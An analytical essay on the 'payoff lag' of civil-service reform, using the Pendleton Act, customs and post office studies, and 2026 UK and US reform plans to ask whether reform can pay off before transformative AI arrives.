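# The payoff lag of civil-service reform under short AI timelines

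## The question and the terms it needs

Civil-service reform is a deliberate change, across many agencies, in how a government hires, protects, pays, organises or manages its permanent staff. Governments attempt it often. In *The Puzzle of Reform*, Williams (2026) counted 131 attempts in six African countries over roughly three decades, or a new one in each country every 1.3 years on average. But a government that decides on a reform this year may wait many years before its agencies perform any better. That delay has become a pressing concern for people who expect artificial intelligence to transform society soon and want governments to be working well when it does.

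Some of them have concluded that reform is too slow to bother with. Their argument, in its plainest form, runs:

1. A capable government would handle the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) better than an incapable one.
2. Civil-service reform takes about a decade to raise a government's capability.
3. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
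4. So reform begun now would come too late.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise in general, but it leaves open how much better, and at which jobs. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that normal levels of government competence may be too low for technically complex problems that arise quickly. She adds that agencies have to build capacity beforehand, because they need time to train staff, probably hire and vet new specialists, and update sensitive systems. She also grants that polarisation and the poor judgement of a few leaders matter, and a better civil service would not obviously fix either. Assessing this premise requires a list of what governments would have to do by the time such AI arrives, and who inside them would do it.

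Most of the research bears on the second premise. The figure of a decade comes from planners. Pahlka and Greenway (2024), in *The How We Need Now*, a reform agenda for the US federal government, describe a long-term effort to build capacity "over the coming decade". GSDRC's *What do we know about civil service reform?*, a guide to research on developing countries, says only that reform can be slow and so can need steady support. Neither source measures how long reform takes, but there are measurements of how long reform laws took to pass and spread, how quickly new recruits replaced old staff, how soon the work of existing staff improved, how fast whole governments rose, and how many reforms lapsed along the way. An emergency, or AI itself, might also speed reform up. Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, takes this view in *A Long Sequence of Small,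 Correct Decisions*. He writes that there may be no decade available for trial and error, so reformers may have to compress the learning into a few years.

The evidence for the third premise consists of forecasts, and forecasters disagree. According to the *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, some heads of leading AI companies suggest that AI could match human intelligence in under five years.

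The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, it follows only that reform begun now may come too late, not that it will. The argument also assumes that a decade-long reform is worth nothing until it is finished, and that AI arrives on a single date. Watney rejects the idea of a single date and expects institutions to make a long, messy series of decisions as the facts change. If he is right, a reform that pays off in year eight could miss the start of the transition and still be in time for much of it. How much these gaps in the argument matter depends on how long the delays actually are and how likely AI is to arrive late, a possibility that slow reform might hedge against.

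### The terms

The civil service is the permanent, unelected staff who carry out a government's work. For example, a trade ministry official who drafts the rules for export licences, and keeps the job when the minister is replaced, is a civil servant. Writers define its scope differently. Williams studies the "core" civil service, mostly administrators and technical experts in central ministries, and excludes nurses and teachers. American historical research includes postal clerks and letter carriers, who made up about a third of the federal workforce in the early 1880s. Much of the best evidence on timing comes from these postal workers, whose work has little in common with assessing an AI system.

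A change counts as civil-service reform when it reaches across many agencies. A government that requires every ministry to appraise each official once a year and tie rewards to the result is carrying out reform, while a single ministry buying new software is ordinary management. Reforms that link individual officials' rewards to their performance are very common, and Williams found 34 attempts.

Patronage means filling government jobs as a reward for political support. The US Post Office filled jobs this way for much of the nineteenth century. According to *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu 2024), the party in power handed out postal jobs and expected its appointees to work in campaigns and pay it part of their salaries. Staff turnover followed the presidential elections.

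A merit system fills jobs by tested ability, usually with some protection from political dismissal. The standard American example is the Pendleton Act of 1883. Congress passed it after Charles Guiteau, who believed President James Garfield owed him a post, assassinated him in 1881. The act replaced political discretion in hiring with rules, shielded officials from political interference and ended compulsory contributions to the party. Two of these changes can take effect at quite different speeds, because an entrance examination affects only people who join after it begins, while protection from dismissal immediately covers everyone in the office.

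Performance is what an agency delivers, as distinct from its rules and its staffing. In the Post Office, Aneja and Xu measured it by errors in delivering the mail. A second study of the Pendleton Act shows why it is worth keeping performance apart from staffing. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, looked at the customs service and found that the reform brought in employees with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover. It did not significantly improve the cost-effectiveness of collecting revenue. (The reform reached few customs districts, so the estimate is imprecise. Aneja and Xu point out that a gain as large as the one they found in the Post Office would fit inside its margin of error.)

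State capacity is a broader term for a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. It includes legal powers, money and technology as well as staff. Watney's example of a government lacking it is one that accidentally leaves a loophole in its semiconductor export controls open for months. He distinguishes capable institutions, which can accomplish the goals they set, from wise ones, which judge well under uncertainty. We can learn a fair amount about capability from research on civil-service reform, but much less about wisdom, and the first premise of the argument plausibly depends on both.

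The term transformative AI goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which defines it as AI that sets off a change in society at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Because the definition rests on effects, a system with narrow abilities could qualify if it sped up science enough.

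An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI, or some stated milestone towards it, will arrive. A good one gives probabilities and not just a date. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. A "short" timeline means arrival within about five years.

### The payoff lag and its four parts

The payoff lag is the time from the decision to reform until performance measurably improves. The clock starts when the people in charge of a government commit themselves to a particular reform. It stops at the first date on which results are measurably better than they would have been without the reform. Between those dates lie four stretches of time:

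- adoption, from the decision until the law or order takes effect;
- rollout, from then until the new rules reach the office in question;
- change in staff or practice, until enough of the people there, or enough of their habits, are different;
- change in performance, until the results improve.

For any one office the lag is the sum of the four.

Suppose a country has a Permit Office that licenses factories through a headquarters and ten regional branches. Party loyalists hold most of the jobs. A new cabinet decides that the Office must hire by examination, and parliament passes the law two years later. In year three the Office publishes a new organisation chart, with a recruitment division near the top, and headquarters holds its first examinations. The examinations reach the branches, which handle nearly all the permits, in year five. About one branch job in twelve falls vacant each year,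 so by year eight a little under a quarter of the branch staff have come in through the examination. These recruits need time to learn the work, and the share of permits with mistakes starts to fall in year nine.

| Part of the lag | Ends when | Year | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | the law takes effect | 2 | 2 years |
| Rollout | examinations reach the branches | 5 | 3 years |
| Change in staff or practice | nearly a quarter of branch staff are new recruits | 8 | 3 years |
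| Change in performance | faulty permits become rarer | 9 | 1 year |

The cabinet could announce success once it had a law in year two and again once it had a chart in year three, but a factory owner applying for a permit would have noticed no change until year nine. A different reform would change these dates. If the law had also banned dismissals for party reasons, and an election fell in year six, the experienced clerks would have kept their jobs through it, and mistakes might have dropped that same year with hardly any new staff in place. Something like this seems to have happened in the Post Office. Xu told the American Economic Association, for *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), that lower turnover appeared to be the main driver of the improvement there, and that the gains showed up around elections.

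Real cases are less tidy than the table, starting with the first part, adoption. Congressman Thomas Jenckes introduced the first American civil-service reform bill in 1865, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*, and the Pendleton Act came eighteen years later. Strictly, adoption took less than eighteen years, because one member's bill is not a government's decision. But a campaigner who has yet to persuade anyone should probably count all eighteen. Adoption also depends on what GSDRC calls windows of opportunity, such as a fiscal crisis under leaders interested in reform, and these are hard to predict. Some reforms may need no new law. In *Reform as Process* (2026), Williams advises reformers to begin with what existing rules permit, partly because this cuts the delay.

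A reform that is rolled out in stages can have several lags. From 1883, the Pendleton Act's rules applied to post offices with more than fifty workers, which covered 23 cities. A second wave began in 1893, and the total eventually reached nearly 600 cities. Most of them waited a decade or more just for the rollout to reach them, so a single figure for the Act's lag is of little use without knowing which cities it covers.

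Some reforms never reach the fourth part. Williams describes policies that governments adopt on paper and that staff come to treat as box-ticking. Such reforms produce no payoff, so they have no payoff lag to measure. An average lag calculated only from successful reforms therefore makes reform look quicker and safer than it is for someone deciding whether to start.

### How researchers measure the delay

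Much of the evidence comes from two related designs. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers measure how much an outcome changed in places that received a reform, then subtract the change over the same years in places that did not. If the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the difference is the effect of the reform. An event study makes this comparison separately for each year before and after the reform, which shows when the effect began and how it grew. *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* (Miller 2023) explains that the years before the reform act as a check, since an apparent effect in those years is a sign that something other than the reform was affecting the outcome.

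In an invented example, if delivery errors fall by 30 per 100,000 letters in the reformed cities and by 10 in the others, the first design gives an estimated effect of 20 fewer errors per 100,000. The second design might show that nearly all of that reduction came in the third year.

Event studies are the natural tool for measuring a lag, but they measure it from the reform's arrival, after adoption and rollout are over. In the online appendix to Aneja and Xu's study, the graph runs from four years before the reform to eight years after it, and year zero is the year the reform reached a given city. Comparing a delay from such a graph directly with a forecast of AI's arrival leaves out adoption and rollout, the first two parts of the lag, which took five of the nine years in the Permit Office.

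Both designs also need places that the reform has not reached. A reform that covers every ministry on the same day leaves nothing to compare with, and such reforms usually bundle many changes, so even a clear improvement is hard to trace to one of them. Williams planned to code the African reforms for statistical analysis but gave up, partly because it was often hard to give a reform a single end date. The results of ministry work are also hard to measure. Careful estimates of timing therefore tend to come from places like post offices and customs houses, which already counted errors or revenue. Far fewer estimates exist for the policy ministries that would have to deal with transformative AI.

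## How long a reform takes to be adopted and to reach most staff

Adoption and rollout, the first two parts of the lag, are fairly easy to date. Legislatures record when they pass laws, and from 1883 the US Civil Service Commission published yearly lists of the offices under its rules. It is harder to decide which date to measure the lag from.

### The Pendleton Act, 1865 to 1921

Jenckes's bill of 1865 failed. A modified version passed in 1871 and set up a commission to advise President Ulysses Grant on reform, but Congress stopped funding it in 1875. Both parties then campaigned for reform, but still no law followed. Meanwhile, the number of federal employees a reform would have to reach grew from just over 50,000 in 1871 to more than 100,000 in 1881, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

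Guiteau shot Garfield in July 1881, and President Chester Arthur signed the Pendleton Act in January 1883. The historian Ari Hoogenboom, whom Aneja and Xu quote, thought the killing gave reformers a simple illustration that a previously uninterested public could grasp. The eighteen months between the shooting and the signing probably show how fast Congress could move once it wanted to. Sixteen years of failed attempts came first, but they may have helped, because the earlier bills and hearings gave Congress drafts and evidence to work from.

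The law did not reach most federal staff for a long time after that.

| Year | Who came under the merit rules |
| --- | --- |
| 1883 | about 10% of federal employees, in Washington, the large customs houses and 23 large post offices |
| 1883–1893 | 30 more post offices, as their staff grew to the threshold of fifty |
| 1893 | 556 more post offices, by order of President Benjamin Harrison |
| 1921 | 80% of the federal civilian workforce |
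| 1950s | roughly 90% of federal jobs |

(The 2023 working paper by Aneja and Xu attributes the 1893 order to William Henry Harrison, who died in 1841. Benjamin was his grandson.)

If coverage had risen steadily between 1883 and 1921, it would have passed 50 per cent in about 1905. It actually rose in jumps, but on this rough estimate the reform took two decades to reach most staff, and reached them forty years after Jenckes's bill.

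### Britain and the American states

Britain took sixteen years to introduce open competition for civil service jobs after a report proposed reforming recruitment, even though the change didn't require a new law. Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan delivered the report in 1854. Its main recommendations, according to Romeo (2026) in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, were to recruit by examination, promote on merit and put first appointments on a uniform footing. The following year, ministers created a Civil Service Commission by Order in Council, which needs no vote in Parliament, but the commission only tested candidates whom departments had already picked. A second order introduced open competition in 1870, though not for the Foreign Office.

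The American states were slower still. Ting, Snyder and colleagues (2011), in *Elections and Reform*, dated the start of each state's general merit system. New York's began in 1883 and Massachusetts's in 1885, but no other state followed until Illinois and Wisconsin in 1905. Half a century after the Pendleton Act, only nine states had a general law. By their dates, half of today's fifty states had one by 1953. West Virginia followed in 1989, and Texas had none when they wrote.

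Most of the states had not decided on a reform during these seventy years, so the period does not measure how long a reform takes once a government has decided on it. The dates do show that the federal government's working example was not enough to make other governments copy it.

Federal money had more influence, within limits. In 1939 Congress amended the Social Security Act so that states wanting federal grants had to adopt merit rules for staff in their welfare, health and unemployment agencies by 1 January 1940. Most states did no more than this, and only six set up a general merit system between 1938 and 1941. In the states that waited until after 1960 to pass a general law, merit rules covered on average less than 20 per cent of employees before the law and more than 60 per cent after it. A funder with a deadline could apparently get merit rules into a few agencies, but the rest of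 the state government might not adopt them for another twenty years.

### Why governments extended the rules in stages

The Civil Service Commission explained its fifty-employee threshold in its report for 1883. It wanted to apply the rules widely enough to test them fairly, but not so widely as to risk "serious inconvenience in case of failure". It also believed that patronage did disproportionate harm in the largest offices, so starting there would address the worst of the problem first.

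Cost probably mattered as well. An open examination needs examiners, a public notice and a ranked list of candidates however many vacancies it fills, and each examination fills more of them in a big office. The act's ban on compulsory party contributions needed none of these, and it applied to every federal worker from the start.

Politicians also resisted reform, because it meant giving up valuable patronage. Ting and colleagues modeled when they would agree to reform. In the model, two parties compete in a series of elections, and each winner chooses between keeping patronage and setting up a merit system. The choice binds the next office-holder, because a personnel system takes time to build or dismantle. Patronage helps whichever party holds office, and it helps more as the party's appointees gain experience. A politician therefore keeps it if she expects her party to win. If she expects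 to lose, keeping it would give her opponents that advantage, and if she cares about her party's later candidates she may prefer to abolish it.

In the model, politicians give up patronage only when they are very likely to lose, and they do so less often when an experienced patronage machine is worth more. In one numerical example, doubling the advantage of experience cuts the chance of a switch away from patronage in a given term from over 10 per cent to under 2 per cent.

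The record of the states fits this reasonably well. Where one party had long dominated the legislature, its average share of the vote in presidential and Senate elections fell from about 61 to 56 per cent over the twenty years before reform. The cities show a sharp drop in the last six years before reform. This evidence compares trends on a graph without controlling for other changes, so it is suggestive at best. The model also predicts that governments will often return to patronage, but few did.

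Harrison's order looks like the same behaviour at the federal level. The Pendleton Act let presidents extend the merit rules to more offices without going back to Congress. Harrison, a Republican, lost the November 1892 election to Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, and left office on 4 March 1893, so he must have issued the 1893 order in his last nine weeks as president. Because the rules covered existing staff as well as new recruits, the order would have protected postal workers appointed under Harrison from the incoming Democrats. That does not prove it was his motive, and Ting and colleagues studied states and cities, not presidents. But if his defeat prompted the order, 556 cities got their reform when they did because of an election result that nobody planning the rollout in 1883 could have predicted.

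### What Britain has scheduled

The British government promised a "complete rewiring of the British state" about a year before the Institute for Government published *Whitehall Monitor 2026* in January 2026. The people in charge of the rewiring then changed. According to *Civil Service Reform 28*, part of an online history of Whitehall reform, Prime Minister Keir Starmer dismissed the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, in February, and Antonia Romeo took over. Starmer was no longer prime minister by November.

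Romeo's objectives for the year, published in April in *Cabinet Secretary and Head of the Civil Service* (Cabinet Office, 2026), include overhauling how the service manages senior officials' performance, refreshing the Civil Service Code, which sets out officials' duties, and ensuring that every department has a plan for adopting AI. None of these had a date. In June, the minister answered a parliamentary question from May about the Code's timetable by restating the intention to refresh it, but gave no timetable (Thomas-Symonds, *Civil Servants*, 2026).

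The largest piece of the programme is a review of the whole service. Ministers first announced it in May with the King's Speech, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out details of 'fundamental review' of civil service performance* (2026). On 10 June, Civil Service World reported that the findings were due in early 2027 (*Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings in early 2027*, 2026). When the Cabinet Office published the terms of reference three weeks later, the review was due to finish by the summer of 2027, according to Dunton's *Cabinet Office sets out terms of reference for civil service review* (2026). The review will cover pay, recruitment, retention and the effects of AI.

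Romeo gave her lecture on the programme on 10 November. EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* (2026) lists the commitments that now have dates:

- The refreshed Code is due in spring 2027.
- The review is due to report before summer 2027.
- For 2026–27, the government has set aside 1 per cent of the senior pay bill for raises linked to performance.

Only the pay change is under way, and Romeo called it a first step. The Institute for Government's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* responded that urgent reform must follow her warning of a "burning platform".

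Most of this needs no new law. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act of 2010, ministers manage the civil service and can change how officials are appraised, trained and promoted. They can also change its Code by publishing a new one and laying it before Parliament. The same act requires recruitment on merit through fair and open competition, so dropping that rule would need new legislation. The review could also recommend changes that need legislation.

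### What the United States has proposed

In the United States, the changes furthest along in 2026 are agency regulations. *The Civil Service Archive*, a catalogue kept by the non-profit Protect Democracy, lists two that the Office of Personnel Management proposed on 2 July. One would replace agencies' existing workforce plans with an annual staffing plan. The other, proposed jointly with the board that hears employees' appeals, would rewrite the procedures for dismissing staff and is part of a wider removal of job protections since 2025. An agency can make such rules without a vote in Congress, but it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments before they take effect.

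Congress still controls a good deal of civil-service policy, including the main pay scales and the preference veterans get in hiring, which only a new statute can change. One recent statute, the Chance to Compete Act, pushes agencies to test applicants' skills and rely less on their self-ratings. It was a modest bill that hardly anyone opposed, but it became law only in December 2024, nearly two years after the House passed it in January 2023.

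Larger plans have mostly not been carried out. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 2* (Schulman and Shriver, 2026) called in August for comprehensive reform of a civil service "built for a bygone era", and Pahlka and Greenway published their own agenda two years earlier. Like Jenckes's bill, neither proposal counts as the start of the lag.

| Step | What it needs | Stage or date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance-linked raises for senior UK officials | a pay decision by ministers | 2026–27 |
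| Refreshed UK Civil Service Code | publication by ministers, then laying before Parliament | due spring 2027 |
| UK review of the civil service | nothing further in order to report | due before summer 2027 |
| Annual staffing plans for US agencies | a regulation | proposed July 2026 |
| New US rules on removal and appeals | a regulation | proposed July 2026 |
| More skills testing in US hiring | an act of Congress | law since December 2024 |

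### Whether the old cases exaggerate the delay

A sceptic could fairly say that 1883 is a poor guide to 2026. Jenckes and Pendleton were trying to create a merit system over the opposition of people who lived off patronage. Britain and the United States already have merit systems, and central offices that can instruct every department at once.

The sceptic is largely right about rollout. A new Code will apply to the entire British civil service, which had 557,825 employees in March 2026, on the day it takes effect. The Pendleton rules took 38 years to reach 80 per cent of the US federal workforce. But even in the nineteenth century, much of the delay came from waiting for someone to decide to extend the rules. A single order by President Harrison brought about ten times as many post offices under them as had been added in the previous decade.

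Adoption does not seem to have sped up nearly as much. Refreshing the Code appeared among Romeo's objectives in April 2026, so revising one document, with no bill to pass, is expected to take about a year. The review will report roughly two and a half years after the promise to rewire the state, and ministers will then have to decide how to respond. An earlier review started no faster. The government committed in June 2021 to the review that became *Governance and Accountability in the Civil Service*, and appointed someone to carry it out in July 2022. Hill (2026), in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*, complains that the same ideas for changing the service keep coming up and are never carried out. He works for Re:State, a think tank that campaigns for such changes, and may be more impatient than most, but these dates support his complaint.

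A merit system can also make the next reform harder. Ting and colleagues point out that civil servants are often an influential interest group that can mobilise against politicians who threaten their job security. This helps protect a good system from being dismantled, but it could also protect an outdated rule about grading or dismissal.

A government with a merit system can probably adopt a change for all its staff in a year or two if the change needs only an executive decision. The evidence for this is thin, mostly British deadlines that are still in the future, one of which has already moved. Changes that need a statute have no typical timeline. The Chance to Compete Act took nearly two years after its first House vote, while the Pendleton Act took eighteen years and passed only after President Garfield was assassinated. If the review keeps to its date, a British official who expects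 transformative AI within five years will have about four and a half of those years left when its findings come out.

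## How fast new hiring rules renew the workforce

Entrance examinations test only new applicants, so they change an office's workforce only as recruits replace departing staff. Once the examination rule applies to an office, the pace of change depends mainly on how many posts the office refills each year.

### The renewal formula

Suppose an agency stays the same size and refills a share s of its posts each year, always under the new rules. After one year, staff from the old system hold a share 1 − s of the posts. In the second year they lose a share s of what they have left, which brings them down to (1 − s)^2. After t years, the share of staff hired under the new rules is

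1 − (1 − s)^t

With s at one in twelve, the formula gives the Permit Office's figure of a little under a quarter after three years. Renewal slows over time because a growing share of vacancies are in posts that new recruits already held.

Under the formula, all staff are equally likely to leave. If new recruits tend to leave sooner than long-serving staff, the agency keeps refilling the same few posts, and the long-serving staff stay longer than the formula predicts.

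### The customs districts after 1883

Moreira and Pérez followed this process in the US customs service. In 1883, the Pendleton Act applied to eleven customs districts that met its threshold of fifty employees, including New York and Port Huron, Michigan. They used the smaller districts as a comparison group. They digitised the staff lists that the federal government published every two years from 1871 to 1893, then looked up the names in earlier censuses to find out what employees had done before they joined.

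The examinations tested practical skills, such as bookkeeping for clerks, and the hiring officer had to choose from the top four scorers. New hires in the posts that required an examination were 11 percentage points less likely than before to have come from unskilled work, and 9 points more likely to have come from a profession such as law or accountancy. Fewer than 10 per cent of recruits had a professional background before the reform, so the proportion roughly doubled.

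Among all staff in these districts, the rise in professional backgrounds was small and not statistically significant. The formula implies a small rise, because when recruits make up a quarter of the staff, a 9-point improvement among them raises the office average by only about 2 points.

By 1893, nearly 60 per cent of employees in the eleven districts had been hired through an examination. Reaching 60 per cent in ten years implies that about 8.8 per cent of staff were replaced each year (s). At that rate, examined recruits would have made up about 24 per cent of staff after three years and 37 per cent after five.

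But customs officers left their jobs at a far higher rate than 8.8 per cent a year. In the comparison group, 47 per cent of employees had left by the next staff list, two years later. The reform cut that by 12.6 percentage points, or 27 per cent, but the reformed districts still lost roughly 19 per cent of their staff a year. If an examination had filled all those vacancies, the new recruits would have made up 88 per cent of staff after ten years.

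The difference comes mostly from exempt posts. The act let districts fill any post paying under $900 a year, and a few top political positions, without an examination. About 20 per cent of posts in the eleven districts were exempt at first, and the reform raised that share by 18 points, leaving about 62 per cent subject to examination. If those posts were renewed at 19 per cent a year, recruits would make up 54 per cent of all staff after ten years, fairly close to the real figure. By this rough calculation, recruits already made up 29 per cent of staff after three years and 40 per cent after five. Renewal therefore began faster than the simple estimate suggests, then slowed as it approached the 62 per cent limit, which more time would not have raised.

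Lower turnover also slowed the renewal of the workforce. Customs officers still had no tenure, and a new administration could dismiss them for belonging to the wrong party, but the head of a district could no longer give the vacancy to a friend, so he had less reason to create one. Almost all of the decline in turnover appears in the staff lists of 1887 and 1891, the first after the presidency changed parties. If turnover had stayed at its old level, about 80 per cent of the posts that required an examination would have had new holders after five years. At the lower rate, the figure was about 65 per cent. The patronage appointees whom reformers wanted to replace also stayed longer. That delays the benefits of reform if they come from better recruits, but helps if they come from experience, as they seem to have done in the Post Office.

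### Why better staff did not bring in more revenue per dollar

None of this measurably raised the revenue the customs service collected per dollar spent. The Civil Service Commission, which had an interest in a good result, reported in 1897 that the cost of collecting customs revenue had fallen by about a quarter. Moreira and Pérez checked this and found that spending had risen by 8 per cent since 1883, while prices fell. Their main estimate of the effect on revenue is near zero, and they can rule out an increase of more than 21 per cent. They could have missed a smaller gain, or an improvement that brought in no extra money, such as clearing imports faster.

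Moreira and Pérez tested whether ten years was too short for the reform to show results. Leaving out the first five years after the reform made little difference, and extending the data to 1903 if anything made the estimates smaller. The twenty-year test is weak evidence, because in 1896 the government extended the examinations to nearly every customs district, leaving hardly any to compare with the original eleven. But if results had been improving slowly as recruits replaced the old staff, the yearly estimates should have been rising before 1893, while the comparison was still clean. Instead, they went up and down with no pattern. A government can apparently wait until most of the renewal is complete and still get no better results.

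In the published version of their study, Moreira and Pérez mostly blame the reform's incomplete reach. Once collectors, who headed the districts, could no longer give away the better-paid posts, they created more low-paid ones, and the share of staff in exempt low-paid posts nearly doubled. Congress fixed the service's main budget in advance, so a district could spend what it saved on one kind of patronage on another. In Burlington, Vermont, the number of posts that required an examination fell from twenty-one to three within a few years. The Commission complained that offices could do this by cutting a post's salary or changing its title. People in the low-paid posts had weaker professional backgrounds, so adding more of them offset some of the improvement elsewhere. The shift in hiring is well documented, but its effect on revenue is inferred.

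The collectors themselves may also have held the service back. Presidents kept appointing them as before until the post disappeared in 1965. To test whether individual collectors mattered, the researchers looked at 33 who died in office, since a death changes the manager for reasons unrelated to the district's performance. The variance of districts' spending was 76 per cent higher than normal around these deaths. Revenue per dollar also varied more than usual, though the evidence for that is weaker. So collectors probably made a difference, but this doesn't prove that collectors chosen on merit would have done better.

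Moreira and Pérez found less support for other explanations. A shift of business between reformed and unreformed districts could have hidden an effect, but importers did not seem to move in either direction. Recruits who owed nothing to a political patron may also have made less effort. Revenue from fines and storage fees, which officers had some freedom to pursue, fell slightly after the reform, but by too little to settle the question.

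### Renewal rates in 2026

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wants agencies to use a competency-based assessment, roughly a test of whether applicants can do the job, for every federal position by the 2027 fiscal year. In 2024 they did so for only about 20 per cent of positions, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026).

How much new hiring rules change the workforce depends on how many people agencies hire, which has varied widely. According to OPM monthly records analysed in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026), the government usually makes about 167,000 permanent hires a year, or 7.7 per cent of the permanent workforce at the start of 2025. It made only 81,000 in 2025. From January to August 2026 it made about 82,000, allowing for late records, which is an annual pace of roughly 6.4 per cent.

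*Civil Service Statistics* (Markson, 2026) reports that 42,855 people joined the civil service in Britain in 2025–26, equal to 7.7 per cent of staff.

| Hiring as a share of staff | New recruits after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.8% (customs districts, simple estimate) | 24% | 37% | 60% |
| 7.7% (usual US rate; UK in 2025–26) | 21% | 33% | 55% |
| 6.4% (US in 2026) | 18% | 28% | 48% |
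| 4.0% (US in 2025) | 12% | 18% | 34% |

If every permanent federal hire from January 2027 were selected through a competency-based assessment, and hiring continued at its 2026 pace, those recruits would make up 18 per cent of staff in January 2030 and 28 per cent in January 2032.

Staff records suggest the formula is about right in ordinary times. At the end of 2024, 16.2 per cent of federal workers had less than two years' experience, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026). The formula gives 15 per cent at the usual hiring rate. By the end of 2025 the actual share had dropped to 10.3 per cent, because the administration's cuts fell disproportionately on newcomers. Such cuts undo renewal because they first remove the people hired under the newest rules.

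Departure rates can overstate how fast the workforce renews. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, puts departures at 22 large agencies in 2025 at 17.6 per cent of staff and hires at 5.9 per cent. With the departure rate, the formula gives 62 per cent new staff after five years, but with the hiring rate it gives 26 per cent. The rates differ because agencies never refilled most of the posts. About 141,000 people left through the deferred resignation programme, which paid staff for some months if they agreed to go. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM responded to the figure in the title by saying agencies had not replaced around 85 per cent of the leavers.

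Hiring rates also differ enormously between agencies. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security made hires equal to 11.2 per cent of its workforce. If that rate continued, 45 per cent of its staff would be new after five years. The Social Security Administration hired 91 people for a workforce of nearly 54,000. At that rate, less than 1 per cent of its staff would have been hired under a new rule after five years. Some of the jobs filled in 2026 are also not permanent. Haddad found that 821 of 822 tax examiners hired by the Treasury were temporary or on fixed terms.

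Faster recruitment would do little to speed up the renewal of the workforce. US agencies took 101 days on average to hire someone in 2024. The British average was 100 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023). OPM wants to cut the US figure to 80 days, which would bring in each recruit three weeks sooner but wouldn't create any more vacancies. At a hiring rate of 7.7 per cent a year, this would raise the share of new staff at any given date by less than half a percentage point.

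Upcoming retirements won't speed up renewal much either. According to figures in Markson's *Young folks* (2026), 12.1 per cent of British civil servants are 60 or over. If all of them left within five years, that would free 2.4 per cent of posts a year, compared with about 2 per cent that retirements free already. In the American federal workforce, only 7.9 per cent of employees were under 30 in January 2026, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. The same analysis puts the share aged 50 and over at around 40 per cent but reports that it fell from 35.7 per cent in 2024, so one of those numbers must be wrong. Many of those closest to retirement have already left. Haddad attributes the slightly low number of retirements in 2026 partly to the departures of 2025.

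### Starting with a few senior or technical posts

These figures describe whole workforces, but a reformer short of time may care about only a few hundred posts. At 7.7 per cent a year, a unit of 50 officials who assess new technologies would refill about four posts annually and have about 11 people hired under the new rules after three years. If the government instead created 25 extra posts and filled them under the new rules, a third of the enlarged unit would be new as soon as those recruits arrived. At current hiring times that could take about four months, if suitable people apply. Time to hire matters a good deal in this case because it makes up most of the wait.

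In a growing group, staff hired under the old system shrink as a share because some leave and newcomers enlarge the group. If a share d leaves each year and the group grows by a share g each year, the share of new staff after t years is 1 − [(1 − d)/(1 + g)]^t. Britain's digital and data profession grew by 13.5 per cent in 2024–25, according to the Institute for Government, while recruitment to the civil service as a whole fell by over 30 per cent. If that growth continued and 6.9 per cent left each year, the current rate for the whole service, 45 per cent of the profession would be new after three years and 63 per cent after five. The true numbers would be lower, because some of the growth comes from better record-keeping and from officials who move over from other work.

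In August 2026 the American government's OPM similarly told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). But the government lost nearly 14,000 information technology managers in 2025, so much of the new hiring may only replace them. Hiring for technical posts isn't necessarily quicker than for others. GAO OIG, the audit agency's inspector general, found that GAO took about 103 days to fill jobs in areas such as contracting and information technology management.

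Senior posts are fewer still. One collector ran each of the eleven reformed customs districts, and presidents tended to replace collectors whenever the White House changed parties. A merit rule for collectors could have taken full effect within a few years, while hires who had passed the examinations were still replacing the existing clerks and inspectors.

Modern evidence from Chile suggests that changing how senior managers are hired and paid can improve results. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that deaths in public hospitals fell by 8 per cent after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for their chief executives. Executives who had studied management replaced doctors with no management training, and the improvement came from the hospitals that recruited better executives. Pay and recruitment changed together,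 so it is hard to tell how much the new selection process would have achieved alone. A hospital chief also usually has more direct control over results than the head of a policy ministry.

A targeted reform must define which posts it covers, and managers can exploit the definition. Customs offices cut salaries or changed job titles to exempt posts from the examinations. If "technical" posts come with better pay or quicker hiring, managers will have a reason to describe ordinary jobs as technical, and the scheme could fill with people it wasn't meant for.

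## Reforms that change the work of staff already in post

A government can change how it pays or supervises its existing staff, or stop politicians from dismissing them, without waiting for vacancies. These reforms reach everyone in the office at once. The best evidence on how soon they improve results comes from the Pendleton Act, although that law had no measurable effect on customs revenue.

### Fewer errors in the post offices

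Aneja and Xu measured post office performance using records that local postmasters could not manipulate. The records came from the Railway Mail Service, which collected mail from post offices and routed it to distant places. Its clerks counted the mail each office had misdirected. The clerks belonged to a separate branch of the Post Office and had no tie to any one city, so they had little reason to hide an office's mistakes. The yearly counts cover 2,319 cities from 1879 to 1901. They understate total errors because they exclude letters misdirected within a city.

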